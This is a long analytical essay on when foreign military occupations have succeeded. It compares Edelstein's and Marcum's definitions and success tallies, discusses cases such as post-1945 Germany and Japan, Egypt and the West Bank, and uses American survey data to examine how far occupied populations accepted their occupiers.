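# Conditions under which military occupations have succeeded

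## What a military occupation is

A military occupation is the control of a territory by a foreign state that intends to leave and does not claim the territory permanently. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria occupied part of France from 1815 to 1818, after Napoleon's final defeat, and the United States occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952. Occupiers usually arrive by winning a war. They then govern the territory, or supervise those who do, until they think it is safe to leave. More than half of the occupations in the best-known comparison failed, and scholars have tried to explain why a few, above all those of West Germany and Japan, went so well. The usual explanations are a common enemy, a believable promise to leave, and a population that prefers the occupier to the available alternatives.

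The definition used here comes from the political scientist David Edelstein, who used it to select the twenty-four occupations since the Napoleonic Wars that he compared in *Occupational Hazards* (2004). The occupier must claim no right to permanent sovereignty, and it must intend from the outset to leave and return control to an indigenous government, though it need not set a date for leaving.

International lawyers define occupation by control. Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, which are annexed to the *Convention (IV) respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as that army has established its authority and can exercise it. Article 43 requires the occupier to keep public order and safety while respecting the laws already in force, unless absolutely prevented.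 The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, quoted by Nicolosi (2011) in *The Law of Military Occupation*, defines occupation as effective control by a power over territory to which it has no sovereign title, without the will of the territory's sovereign. According to Benvenisti (2015), the law of occupation fills a gap in government until the ousted government returns.

Humanitarian law contains no clear-cut standard for when an occupation begins or ends, as Ferraro, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out, so courts have had to improvise. Nicolosi reports that in 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia listed some signs of occupation: the enemy's forces have surrendered, lost or withdrawn; the local authorities can no longer function; the occupier has set up a temporary administration and enforces its orders; and it has enough troops on the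 spot or within reach. An army still fighting its way in is usually an invader and not yet an occupier.

The idea that an occupier does not gain sovereignty over the territory it holds is fairly recent. Nicolosi explains that in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, effective control was enough to acquire sovereignty, and a conqueror could annex land or give it to a third state before the war ended. French courts began to rule otherwise in the early nineteenth century, and in 1861 the American jurist Henry Halleck distinguished the rights of an occupier from those of a complete conqueror. This makes 1815 a sensible starting date for a count of occupations.

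### What does not count

In *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 occupations that followed wars between states, Marcum (2015) distinguishes occupation from similar arrangements by who governs the territory and who claims to own it. An occupier governs without claiming ownership.

In an annexation, the foreign state claims the territory permanently. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine, which it meant to keep, but occupied six other French departments only until France had paid reparations. Colonial rule is harder to distinguish from occupation, because colonial governments often spoke of eventual independence, which Britain did finally grant India. Edelstein separates the two on the grounds that colonial governments were willing to stay indefinitely in the meantime. He also excludes short interventions in which the intervening power took little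 political control, such as the American invasion of Grenada in 1983.

Edelstein's rule excludes wartime conquests such as Germany's control of France in the Second World War. People usually call this an occupation, but Germany planned to stay in control and lost France only because it was defeated.

Edelstein also excludes United Nations administrations, such as the one that ran East Timor from 1999 to 2002. He argues that the population often welcomes the UN, and that sharing the work among many countries reduces the pressure to withdraw. This is a slightly odd argument in a study of when people tolerate foreign rule, since it excludes some of the cases where they are most welcoming. Marcum gives a cleaner reason, which is that the parties normally agree to a UN administration in advance, so nobody has seized the territory. Benvenisti's full definition, however, expressly covers international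 organisations like the UN. Edelstein calls that definition similar to his own, but his quotation of it replaces the words about international organisations with an ellipsis.

### Did the occupier mean to leave?

The bigger difference between the two definitions is intention. Benvenisti's has only factual requirements, as Ronen (2008) observes in *Illegal Occupation and Its Consequences*. Edelstein's depends on what a government was planning, which is hard to establish because governments are divided, change their minds, and have good reasons to lie about their plans.

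Edelstein counts American rule of the Philippines, which he dates from 1898 to 1945, as an occupation, though he grants that some would call it colonialism. His evidence is that American leaders argued intensely over whether to annex the islands, and that a war against Filipino insurgents made them increasingly reluctant to stay. By 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt was describing the Philippines as America's heel of Achilles. But regret nine years after the takeover does not show that the United States planned from the outset to give the islands up. The classification is also legally doubtful, because Spain ceded the islands by treaty in December 1898, giving the United States the kind of sovereign title that an occupier is not supposed to claim.

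After the First World War, France held Syria under a League of Nations mandate that was supposed to prepare the country for independence. Formally, this looks much more like an occupation than the Philippines does. Edelstein excludes it because the evidence suggests that the French saw their presence as more permanent than temporary. He relies on the historian David Fromkin, who judged that France treated the pledge of independence as window-dressing. Yet Edelstein includes the British mandates in Iraq and Palestine, which had the same legal form, so the distinction depends entirely on his reading of British and French motives. Ronen would treat a mandate as a recognised title to territory, which would exclude all three.

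The date of departure does not help identify an occupation either. The last French troops left Syria in April 1946, and the Philippines became independent from the United States that July. France, the excluded power, would look more temporary than the United States if exit dates were the only test.

Marcum rejects the intention test for reasons like these. Historians still disagree about what France wanted in the Rhineland after 1918, even though that case is well documented. He prefers to ask whether a state has publicly taken over the government of a territory and whether it has formally declared the territory its own. The state's private aims then become another factor that might affect the result.

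This seems the better way to build a dataset, but Edelstein's test identifies a real difference. A state that intends to leave must set up an arrangement that will survive without it. Stability takes years to build, while both the occupier and the occupied want the occupation to end quickly. A state that plans to stay forever doesn't face that problem. The intention to leave therefore belongs in the definition, as long as conclusions don't rely heavily on cases like the Philippines, where the occupier's intention has to be guessed.

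### Security and comprehensive occupations

Occupiers also differ in how much they try to change. A security occupation aims only to stop the territory from becoming a threat or destabilising its region, and leaves the political and economic system alone. Edelstein's example is the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War, where none of the occupying powers ultimately hoped to install a particular government. A comprehensive occupation has the same purpose, but the occupier also tries to build a certain political system and a working economy, as in the famous cases of Germany and Japan after 1945. Edelstein argues that great powers rebuild a defeated country because they expect a rebuilt one to be safer or more useful to them.

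Seventeen of his twenty-four cases are comprehensive occupations and seven are security occupations. He treats the two types as ends of a scale. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, he lists France in 1815–18 as a security occupation, although the goals he records for it include restoring a stable monarchy, which seems close to choosing France's political system. He also sets aside two rarer types. Some occupiers hold territory as collateral until a debt is paid, as the Germans did in France after 1871, and some act as caretakers until a settlement is reached, as Britain did in Eritrea after the Second World War.

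Comprehensive occupations are hard to reconcile with Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, which allows an occupier to change the laws in force only as an exception. American officials in Japan, for example, drafted a new constitution. The most celebrated occupations in history made such changes on a large scale.

### The West Bank since 1967

Israel captured the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip in the war of June 1967. Edelstein lists the West Bank and Gaza as a security occupation. This case is a good test of the definition because Israel's control has lasted for more than half a century and people disagree about whether Israel intends to leave.

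Israel does not accept the label. It regards the West Bank as disputed territory whose future should be decided by negotiation, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli think tank, also points to Iraq. The occupation there officially ended on 28 June 2004, when the American-led coalition handed authority to an interim government, even though its troops stayed. The center argues that the same should hold for the areas that Israel handed to the Palestinian Authority in the 1990s. But the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Edelstein, writing in 2004 with about 150,000 foreign troops still in Iraq, held that the occupation there was continuing in practice.

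The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, addressed the issue in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The Court applied Article 42 and treated the capacity to exercise authority as decisive, whether or not soldiers are present. It used this reasoning for Gaza, which Israeli troops and settlers had left by 2005. Israel still controlled the borders, the movement of people and goods, and import and export taxes, so it kept obligations there in proportion to its control. The West Bank was a simpler case because, according to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, Israel alone administers more than 60 per cent of the area and has kept significant control over security in the parts where it transferred powers.

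The Court also said that the law of occupation assumes a temporary situation that cannot transfer sovereignty but sets no deadline, so length alone does not change an occupation's legal status. Yusuf (2024), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, went further. He argued that an occupation this long is closer to colonial occupation or conquest, and that its excessive length is a separate reason to call it illegal.

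The Court gave more weight to permanence. By 2023 about 465,000 Israeli settlers lived in the West Bank and some 230,000 more in East Jerusalem, where Israel has applied its own law since the occupation began. In its opinion, *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), the Court held by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence is unlawful. Its grounds, quoted in UNRIC's *International justice*, include "annexation and an assertion of permanent control". The opinion carries legal authority but is not binding (United Nations, 2024).

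If the Court is right about permanent control, the West Bank no longer fits Edelstein's definition, which requires an intention to leave. He could reply that his test concerns intentions at the outset, but that reply is weaker than it seems because Israel started establishing settlements in 1967, the year the occupation began. The West Bank is still an occupation in law, because the legal definition does not require an intention to leave. If it did, a state could shed its duties to the population simply by deciding to stay. Edelstein scores the West Bank as a failure, but it is a poor example of a state trying to hand territory back, so it should not count for much as evidence about how temporary occupations go.

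### Germany and Japan after 1945

Discussions of the subject focus mostly on these two cases. The dates, powers and troop numbers in the table come from Edelstein, who warns that force sizes varied widely within each occupation.

| | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1945–52 | 1945–52 |
| Main occupying powers | United States, United Kingdom, France | United States |
| Troops | 400,000 | 450,000 at first, fewer later |
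| Form of government | Allied military government in each zone; from 1949 an elected West German government under Allied supervision | The existing Japanese government, under the orders of an American commander |

Germany had no national government left after its surrender in May 1945. The four victors, including the Soviet Union, took supreme authority, divided the country into zones and governed each through a military commander. In 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany), with its own parliament and chancellor, but the western Allies kept important powers. The occupation's end date is open to dispute. The Allies signed an agreement to end it in 1952, but the agreement took effect only in May 1955. The start date is also unclear. Marcum counts from May 1945, although Allied forces were already governing Aachen in 1944. Edelstein's table omits the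 Soviet zone. He excludes Soviet control of Central and Eastern Europe in general because, he argues, it would be hard to identify an end date before 1989.

In Japan the Americans kept the emperor, the cabinet and the civil service, and worked through them. General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, gave instructions to Japanese ministers, who had to carry them out. Governing through a territory's own leaders and officials is called indirect rule. The occupation of most of Japan formally ended in April 1952, when the peace treaty came into force. The United States kept control of the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, until 1972, and Edelstein counts this as a separate occupation.

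## What counts as success, and how often occupations succeed

Edelstein counts seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures among the twenty-four occupations he studied. He judges success by what the occupier gained, so an occupation can count as a success even if the occupied country ended up poor, unfree or at war. One of his seven successes is the Soviet occupation of North Korea. Other scholars use different standards, which change both the success rate and the list of successes.

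### Edelstein's measure

Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it protects the occupier's interests long after the troops have left, and if that result outweighs the burdens of occupying. The interests are mostly about security. At a minimum the territory must not become a threat again, and ideally it becomes a friend, as West Germany and Japan did. The burdens include supplying soldiers and administrators and losing lives to resistance. There are also indirect burdens, such as giving up other uses of the army or starting a quarrel with a third country. Occupying the Philippines, for instance, gave the United States a base in the Pacific but also a rivalry with Japan.

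An occupation with very high costs can pass this test if enough is at stake, and even one with low costs can fail if it achieves little. There is no formula for weighing costs against achievements, so Edelstein makes a summary judgement. He estimates costs from the length of the occupation and a rough number of troops, because he has no simple way to measure indirect costs. He admits that the verdicts are subjective but thinks that changing a few marginal ones would not substantially alter his conclusions.

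One of Edelstein's four reasons why occupations are hard to score is that success is a matter of degree. In 1945 the western Allies and the Soviet Union each occupied part of Austria, and each side wanted the country in its own bloc. Ten years later they all left and Austria became neutral. Edelstein scores the western occupation as a success, because Austria became a liberal democracy with an open economy, and the Soviet one as a failure, because Austrian voters rejected communism. But the Soviets also got some of the reparations they wanted and achieved their aim of keeping Austria out of the western bloc, so "mixed" looks like a better label for their occupation.

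Another problem is that occupiers decide when to leave, and they usually wait until the territory is stable enough for them to claim some success. Counting the territories that were stable when the occupier left would therefore make most occupations look successful. For this reason, Edelstein insists on weighing results against the time and resources spent. If an occupier needs seventy years to make a territory stable, that length of time should count against it.

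Goals can also change during an occupation. Edelstein gives occupiers some credit for reaching lesser goals than the ones they started with, which is reasonable but makes it easier for an occupation to count as a success. His table of initial goals for West Germany begins with keeping the country as an ally against the Soviet threat, so the occupation gets credit for a goal that the Americans adopted partway through. As he notes elsewhere, the inclination in 1945 was to limit German industrial power, and the United States reversed that policy only once the Cold War had begun.

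Whether an occupation counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. When the United States left Cuba in 1902, its military governor, Leonard Wood, boasted that the Americans had built a republic there in little over three years. They had to reoccupy the island in 1906. The American occupation of South Korea, by contrast, ended in 1948 on bad terms with the new president, Syngman Rhee, and the alliance became firm only after the Korean War of 1950–53. Edelstein wants results that last "well after the occupation concludes", but he never specifies a number of years.

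### The 2004 count

These are Edelstein's verdicts, with the main occupying powers and his dates.

| Outcome | Comprehensive occupations | Security occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Success (7) | Italy (Britain and US, 1943–47); western Austria (western Allies, 1945–55); West Germany (western Allies, 1945–52); Japan (US, 1945–52); Ryukyus (US, 1945–72); North Korea (Soviet Union, 1945–48) | France (Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria, 1815–18) |
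| Mixed (4) | Palestine (Britain, 1919–47); Saar (France, 1920–35); South Korea (US, 1945–48) | Ili, in western China (Russia, 1871–81) |
| Failure (13) | Egypt (Britain, 1882–1954); Cuba (US, 1898–1902); Philippines (US, 1898–1945); Haiti (US, 1915–34); Dominican Republic (US, 1916–24); Iraq (Britain, 1918–32); eastern Austria (Soviet Union, 1945–55); Cambodia (Vietnam, 1979–89) | Cuba (US, 1906–09); Istanbul (France, Britain and Italy, 1918–23); German Rhineland (France, Britain and US, 1918–30); West Bank and Gaza (Israel, from 1967); Lebanon (Israel, 1982–2000) |

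The success rate is 29 per cent, or 46 per cent if the mixed cases count as successes. Edelstein left out the occupations of Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, which were still going on in 2004. He kept the occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, which was also unfinished but had already lasted 37 years.

Nine of the seventeen comprehensive occupations were successful or mixed, against two of the seven security occupations. Edelstein suggests, cautiously, that occupations may do better as they become more ambitious, but the difference probably comes from timing. All six of the comprehensive successes began between 1943 and 1945. Of the nine comprehensive occupations that began at any other time, none succeeded, two had mixed results and seven failed. That is slightly worse than the record of the security occupations, none of which date from the 1940s, so the table gives no good reason to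 think that ambition itself helps.

Edelstein's 2008 book, also called *Occupational Hazards*, covers 26 cases since 1815. According to a review quoted by his publisher, the number of successes is still seven, which lowers the success rate from 29 to 27 per cent. His central argument also stayed much the same. He holds that success takes a long and massive commitment, which tends to provoke nationalist resistance.

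### Compliance by the elite

Marcum asks the narrower question of whether the leaders of the occupied territory had committed themselves to the occupier's main goals by the time the occupation ended. The commitment can be a treaty, new institutions, a completed payment or a transfer of territory. He uses the occupier's initial goals, so settling for less doesn't count as success, and he treats partial compliance as failure. He also counts an occupation as a failure if the occupier gives up and leaves without a commitment, as he thinks Israel did in Gaza in 2005, or if an armed opponent drives it out. By this standard, 54 of the 134 finished occupations he studied succeeded, which is 40.3 per cent, although he gives the figure as 41.6.

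Marcum leaves out cost because political goals cannot be converted into money. Iraq is a rare case with usable figures. Early estimates of the war's cost were $50–60 billion, while one project's total for Iraq, Afghanistan and related long-term expenses was about $3.1 trillion for 2001–13. Even so, nobody can put a dollar value on what the United States was trying to achieve. Avoiding false precision is reasonable, but ignoring cost means that an occupier that stays for decades until local leaders give in scores the same as one that gets its way in a year.

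Marcum also ignores what happens after an occupation ends. He argues that too many other causes intervene, and that people who know the sequel will judge the occupier unfairly. For example, it would be wrong to say that the Allied occupation of France failed in 1818 because Prussian troops were occupying France again in 1871. The argument is convincing for a gap of fifty-three years, but less so for the four years between the first American occupation of Cuba, which Marcum scores as a success, and the second. He asks whether the United States would have left in 1902 if it had foreseen the return in 1906. If not, the Americans left before the job was done, which is a kind of failure even if they could not have known it.

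Marcum's overall rate depends heavily on which occupations he includes. Unlike Edelstein, he counts wartime conquests. His list includes thirty-one occupations that Germany, Italy and Japan began between 1933 and 1944, and he scores only one of them, the German occupation of Luxembourg, as a success. Without these thirty-one, the rate would be 53 out of 103, or 51 per cent. Edelstein's 29 per cent and Marcum's 40 per cent are therefore based on different standards of success and very different lists of occupations.

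### Profit, democracy and welfare

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined whether a conqueror can take more out of an industrial economy than it spends on holding it. By that test, the French in the Saar might rank well, because they profited from the region's coal even though its inhabitants voted in 1935 to rejoin Germany.

Studies of nation-building often define success as a lasting liberal democracy and a working economy. Edelstein cites *Lessons from the Past* (2003), Minxin Pei and Sara Kasper's study of the American record, as an example. He objects that democracy is at most a means to the occupier's security, and that many occupations never attempt it. The Allies who occupied France in 1815–18 wanted a stable monarchy, so it would be odd to say they failed because they left a king on the throne.

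Judging occupations by whether they produce democracy also measures the country at least as much as the occupier. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes examined seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. Interveners who sponsored elections and similar reforms had little success in producing democracy unless the country already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some experience of representative government. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, the weak and poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies. An occupier in Germany therefore starts with a large advantage over one in Haiti, however well either governs.

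These findings cover regime change, which overlaps only partly with occupation because a foreign state can overthrow a government and then leave. The same caveat applies to evidence on Edelstein's own criterion, the occupier's interests. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them.

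None of these standards measures whether the occupied people were better off. A civil war, for example, harms the inhabitants whether or not it harms the intervener. More than 40 per cent of states that go through regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to the research summary quoted in Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011). The interventions may not have caused all of those wars, since states that attract foreign intervention are often unstable already. A reply to Downes in Boston Review proposes judging forcible regime change by its effectiveness, its unintended consequences and its ethics, and condemning it if it does badly on any of the three. Neither Edelstein nor Marcum scores occupations this way, and doing so would be difficult because it would require estimating how each population would have fared without the occupation.

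### Egypt: Edelstein against Ferguson

Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 to protect the Suez Canal and its economic interests, and repeatedly promised to leave. Sources disagree on when it did. Marcum dates the end of the occupation to 1936 and Edelstein to 1954, while Mansel (2004), in *Overbearing and undermining*, says the troops left 74 years after the invasion, which would be 1956. Edelstein acknowledges that Britain kept its rivals from controlling the canal and built valuable infrastructure, but he still classes the occupation as a failure because it was long and costly and fed an Egyptian nationalism hostile to Britain.

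The British historian Niall Ferguson considers Britain's occupation of Egypt a success. According to Edelstein, he argues that Britain secured its passage through the canal and that Egyptians' lives ultimately improved. Ferguson regards Britain's broken promises to leave as part of the method. A hostile review by the World Socialist Web Site (2004) quotes him praising the idea of "promising to leave—provided you do not actually mean it or do it". A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Colossus* (2004) quotes his wider complaint that the United States' imperial undertakings have so often been short-lived.

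Edelstein replies that a state which has rejected annexation should want a stable result without the expense of an occupation. He adds that Britain might have kept its access to the canal without the occupation, which lasted much longer and cost much more than any British leader had expected. Part of this disagreement is about what an occupation is for. Ferguson is defending empire, where the aim is to stay, while Edelstein is judging occupiers who are supposed to be trying to hand the territory back, and by that standard seventy-two years is very slow.

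Ferguson has a better case on cost than Edelstein allows. According to History News Network, the British made Egyptian peasants bear the financial burden of the occupation and "triumphed all along the line". If Egyptians were paying, the occupation cost Britain less than its length suggests, but that also weakens Ferguson's claim that it was good for Egyptians.

Later events support Edelstein's judgement that the occupation of Egypt failed. The last British troops left in June 1956, and about six weeks later, in July, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, ending the arrangement that the occupation was supposed to protect. Britain and France invaded that autumn to get the canal back, but failed. Marcum also scores Egypt as a failure. Even if Ferguson were right, Edelstein's total would only rise from seven successes to eight, or a third of the list.

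### The Ryukyus and North Korea

The American occupation of the Ryukyu Islands is hard to reconcile with the verdict on Egypt. It lasted 27 years and began with about 20,000 troops. Edelstein describes it as lengthy and costly, and records mostly passive resistance by the population. He scores it as a success because the islands stayed under American control until they passed to Japan in 1972.

The first goal he lists, however, is to retain control of strategically important islands. By that standard, every extra year of control is an achievement, which is roughly how Ferguson reasons about Egypt. The goal also fits poorly with a definition based on the intention to leave. The verdict is easier to defend on the basis of what happened afterwards. Japan remained an American ally and the United States kept its bases on Okinawa, whereas Britain had neither an ally nor a base in Egypt after it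 left.

The Soviet Union wanted a friendly communist state in North Korea, and it had one after a three-year occupation with about 100,000 troops. North Korea stayed in the communist bloc throughout the Cold War, although its leader, Kim Il Sung, was one of the bloc's more independent rulers. Marcum also scores this as a success, but his account shows that an elite's compliance can be a poor guide to what the population wants. The Soviets first worked with Cho Mansik, the most popular politician in Pyongyang. In January 1946 they demanded that he support a plan for a five-year international trusteeship for Korea. Cho refused, resigned and was soon arrested. The Soviets then promoted Kim, who accepted the plan in return for the top job.

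Edelstein's entry on the Soviet occupation of North Korea also omits a consequence of the Korean War. Kim's army invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Edelstein's entry on South Korea records that the war cemented the alliance between Seoul and Washington. An American alliance on the border of a Soviet client was a strategic loss for Moscow. Edelstein faults the American occupation of the Philippines for provoking a rivalry with Japan, so by the same logic the war should count against the Soviet occupation. It may not be enough to turn a success into a failure, but it makes "mixed" a plausible verdict.

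The score also doesn't reflect how North Koreans have lived since. Edelstein lists the decades of authoritarian rule that followed the American occupation of the Dominican Republic among its failures, but his entry for North Korea does not mention the decades of authoritarian rule there. He could defend the difference, because the Americans had set out to build stable political institutions and the Soviets had set out to build a communist state. But then a dictatorship counts against an occupier only if the occupier was trying to create something else.

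### Recoding the cases

Twenty of Edelstein's twenty-four cases also appear on Marcum's list, some with different dates, so their standards can be compared on the same occupations. Edelstein counts seven of the twenty as successes (35 per cent), and Marcum counts eleven (55 per cent). Marcum's eleven include all seven of Edelstein's, plus Cuba in 1898–1902, British Iraq, the Saar and eastern Austria.

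At least two of these additions are doubtful. The United States reoccupied Cuba within five years, and Marcum's list includes a second British occupation of Iraq in 1941, less than nine years after the first ended. Requiring a result to last ten years would remove both, leaving at most nine successes out of twenty.

Now suppose an occupation succeeds if the territory is a democracy ten years after the occupation ends. Six of Edelstein's twenty-four cases clearly pass: Italy, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyus and both parts of Austria. The Philippines would be a seventh, although Ferdinand Marcos ended its democracy in 1972. Palestine is still a mixed case, because Israel was a democracy in the late 1950s while Jordan and Egypt ruled the West Bank and Gaza. Cuba and Lebanon are arguable, because both held elections but neither had a secure democracy.

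| Case | Edelstein: lasting security gains against cost | Marcum: elite commitment at the end | Democracy after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Failure | Failure | No |
| North Korea | Success | Success | No |
| Ryukyus | Success | Success | Yes |
| Cuba, 1898–1902 | Failure | Success | Arguable |
| Eastern Austria | Failure | Success | Yes |
| Successes overall | 7 of 24 (29%) | 11 of the 20 shared cases (55%) | 6 or 7 of 24 (25–29%) |

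The democracy standard gives almost the same success rate as Edelstein's, but for a different set of countries. It drops France and North Korea and adds eastern Austria, which became a democracy although the Soviet Union had not wanted that outcome.

Five occupations meet all three standards: Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan and the Ryukyus. The United States took part in all five, and each began between 1943 and 1945.

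## Acceptance by the occupied population

None of the five occupations that meet all three standards faced much armed resistance. The usual explanation is that the population accepted the occupier, but people may also not resist for other reasons, such as fear. An occupier that mistakes fear for acceptance may not discover the mistake until it starts withdrawing its troops.

### Four kinds of quiet

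Acceptance means that people judge the occupation to be better, for now, than the available alternatives. Edelstein describes populations that see the occupier as a "necessary evil". Acceptance is a much weaker attitude than believing the occupier has a right to rule, which political scientists call legitimacy. Someone can think the foreigners should not have come, want them gone eventually, and still prefer their presence to a civil war.

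Acquiescence means not resisting, for whatever reason. Some people acquiesce because they accept the occupation, some because they are too frightened, hungry or tired to resist, and some because they are hiding their opposition until they see a chance to act.

| State of mind | What people think | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a right to rule | The occupier is entitled to govern | They want it to stay even when a decent native government is ready to take over |
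| Acceptance | The occupation beats the alternatives for now | Support rises and falls with the alternatives, and people volunteer help that nobody could force from them |
| Mere acquiescence | Resistance is too dangerous or hopeless | They obey orders but volunteer nothing, and complain more as their fear fades |
| Hidden opposition | The occupier should go, but it is unsafe to say so | Answers depend on who is asking, and trouble starts when the troops thin out |

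For most occupations, the historical record shows only whether people fought. That is not enough to tell these states apart.

### Why nationalism makes acceptance rare

Nationalism is the belief that a nation should govern itself. A committed nationalist therefore objects to foreign rule even when the occupier keeps the streets safe and pays teachers on time. This is why a long occupation, which Edelstein thinks success requires, also tends to provoke resistance.

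Foreign rule also gives local politicians a cause. Anderson's *Western Nationalism and Eastern Nationalism* describes how some Asian nationalists of the early twentieth century adopted the European idea of an unbridgeable divide between East and West to mobilise people against foreign domination. People can therefore come to resent a ruler's foreignness more over time, even if the ruler's behaviour stays the same.

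Edelstein argues that even a small minority of nationalists can make an occupation more burdensome than the occupier will accept. An occupier that plans to leave anyway has a limited stake in the place, so its opponents can succeed without defeating its army if they make staying look worse than leaving. They also choose where to attack, while the occupier has to guard every road and police station.

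Iraq had about 25 million people in 2004. If one in a thousand had taken up arms, roughly 150,000 foreign troops would have faced 25,000 fighters. Finding those fighters depends heavily on tips from their neighbours. People who accept the occupation have a reason to supply tips, but people who merely acquiesce will probably stay silent, which is most of what an insurgent needs from them.

### Hechter's theory of alien rule

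The sociologist Michael Hechter argues that, contrary to common assumption, "alien rulers", whom the governed see as outsiders, can earn legitimacy by governing fairly and effectively. An outsider may even have an advantage in a divided society, because it doesn't belong to any of the local factions. Hechter applies this idea in his book *Alien Rule*, which includes the chapter *Resistance to Alien Rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2014) and others on Iraq, military occupation and academic receivership, in which a university puts an outsider in charge of a troubled department.

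The American military government's opinion surveys in Germany, summarised in *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970), provide some direct evidence that people can value a foreigner's impartiality. In November 1948 the interviewers asked about a plan to spread the losses of the war more evenly across the population. Among those in the American zone who knew about the plan, 40 per cent wanted the Americans to carry it out and 26 per cent wanted German authorities to do it. Almost everyone who preferred the Americans said that they would be more just or more objective. This view was especially common among people who expected to receive money, so some of them may have expected a better payout from the Americans.

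### Taiwan and Korea

Hechter's main historical test compares two Japanese colonies, Taiwan and Korea. Japan took Taiwan from China's Qing dynasty in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and held both until 1945. Koreans resisted more. In March 1919 huge crowds across Korea demonstrated for independence, and Japanese forces killed hundreds of people by their own count and thousands by Korean counts. Taiwanese guerrillas also fought hard in the early years, and a serious revolt broke out in 1915. But from 1921 leading Taiwanese petitioned Tokyo for their own elected assembly, seeking better terms within the empire.

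In *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), Hechter, Ioana Matesan and Chris Hale explain the difference by arguing that resistance requires both a supply of people willing to take part and a demand for national self-determination. The supply grows when the ruler strips native elites of their authority and gives them little reason to cooperate, while fair and effective foreign rule reduces the demand. On their account, Japan gave Taiwan's elites better opportunities and governed the island more fairly, so resistance there was weaker.

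Taiwan and Korea were very different places before the Japanese arrived. Korea had been a single kingdom for centuries. Taiwan was a frontier of the multi-ethnic Qing empire, whose Manchu rulers were foreigners to most of their Chinese subjects. Nationalism was not a big part of Qing rule, according to the blog primer *Understanding Taiwanese Nationalism*. The demand for self-determination may therefore have been lower in Taiwan before Japanese rule began, and a comparison of the two colonies can't separate the effects of that difference from the effects of good government.

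Mild rule could also be a result of acceptance rather than its cause, since it is easier to rule mildly where few people rebel. But Japan relaxed its rule in Korea after the 1919 protests, so resistance seems to have led to better government there.

A third difficulty is that the study measures resistance, which could be low in every row of the table above. Resistance in Taiwan fell after Japanese forces had killed thousands of guerrillas, and fear could explain much of the decline. Japan also claimed both territories permanently, so neither was an occupation as defined here. The Taiwanese were deciding how to live with a ruler that meant to stay, which is different from deciding whether to tolerate one for a few years.

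The comparison shows that foreign rule provokes much more resistance in some places than in others, but it is weak evidence that fairness is the reason.

### Asking the Germans

The surveys in Germany are much better evidence of what people thought. The Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) set up a survey unit in October 1945 and ran 72 major surveys over the next four years. The first ones covered only 331 to 466 people each, but by April 1947 the unit was interviewing about 3,000 people in 241 communities. It chose them from the files of ration-card holders, which were an almost complete list of the population because practically everyone needed a ration card to eat.

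Respondents may have been guarded, because they were talking to an army that had just conquered them. The interviewers, at first German-speaking Americans and later trained Germans, promised anonymity but told respondents who was paying for the survey. Frederick Williams, who directed the unit, recalled that almost everybody agreed to an interview, which he credited to the occupying force's authority and prestige. The high acceptance rate was excellent for the sample, but people who agreed for that reason were less likely to answer candidly.

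The Americans knew that people might flatter their occupiers, and they tried to measure it. A 1946 questionnaire tested sincerity with a "flattery" scale, a set of questions that gave people a chance to praise the occupying powers. Political prisoners, presumably interned Nazis, were among the groups most likely to give democratic answers, but they had good reason to say what their captors wanted to hear.

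A better test came in November 1948, when two teams put the same questions to separate samples in West Berlin, one identifying itself as the military government and the other as a German polling institute. Answers differed significantly on a third of the questions, by up to 17 points, with the largest gaps on questions about American prestige. Leo Crespi, then the unit's chief, suggested allowing a margin of about ten points on such topics. Even that may be too small for the early surveys. The test took place during the Soviet blockade, in what was probably the most pro-American city in Germany, so respondents had less reason to hide their views than Bavarians did in 1946.

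These are some of the results for the American zone.

| Question | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the occupation a national humiliation? | April 1946 | Yes 30%, no 62% |
| Have the Americans helped or hindered reconstruction? | November 1945 | Helped 70% |
| | September 1946 | Helped 44% |
| | January 1948 | Helped 55% |
| | August 1948 | Helped 63% |
| Should all four occupying powers withdraw, as the Soviet Union proposes? | August 1948 | For 39%, against 49% |
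| | November 1948 | For 34%, against 57% |
| | June 1949 | For 43%, against 46% |

Even if ten points of the "no" answers about humiliation were insincere, as Crespi's margin allows, "no" would still lead by 52 to 40. The figures on withdrawal are less reliable, because the same adjustment would reverse the results for August 1948 and June 1949. Changes between surveys are more reliable than the percentages in any one survey, because the same military government asked the questions each time.

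Opposition to withdrawal rose while the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin and fell after the blockade ended in May 1949. The share who named Soviet aggression or a communist coup as a likely result of withdrawal also fell, from 24 to 16 per cent. These changes look like acceptance rather than a belief that the Americans had a right to rule Germany, since people who believed that would have had no reason to change their minds when the danger eased. However, the proposal came from Moscow, so the answers partly measure distrust of the Soviets. In West Berlin, 51 per cent favoured the plan in August 1948, during the blockade, although Berliners were consistently more pro-American than people in the zone. This was probably because the plan would also have removed the Soviet army surrounding them.

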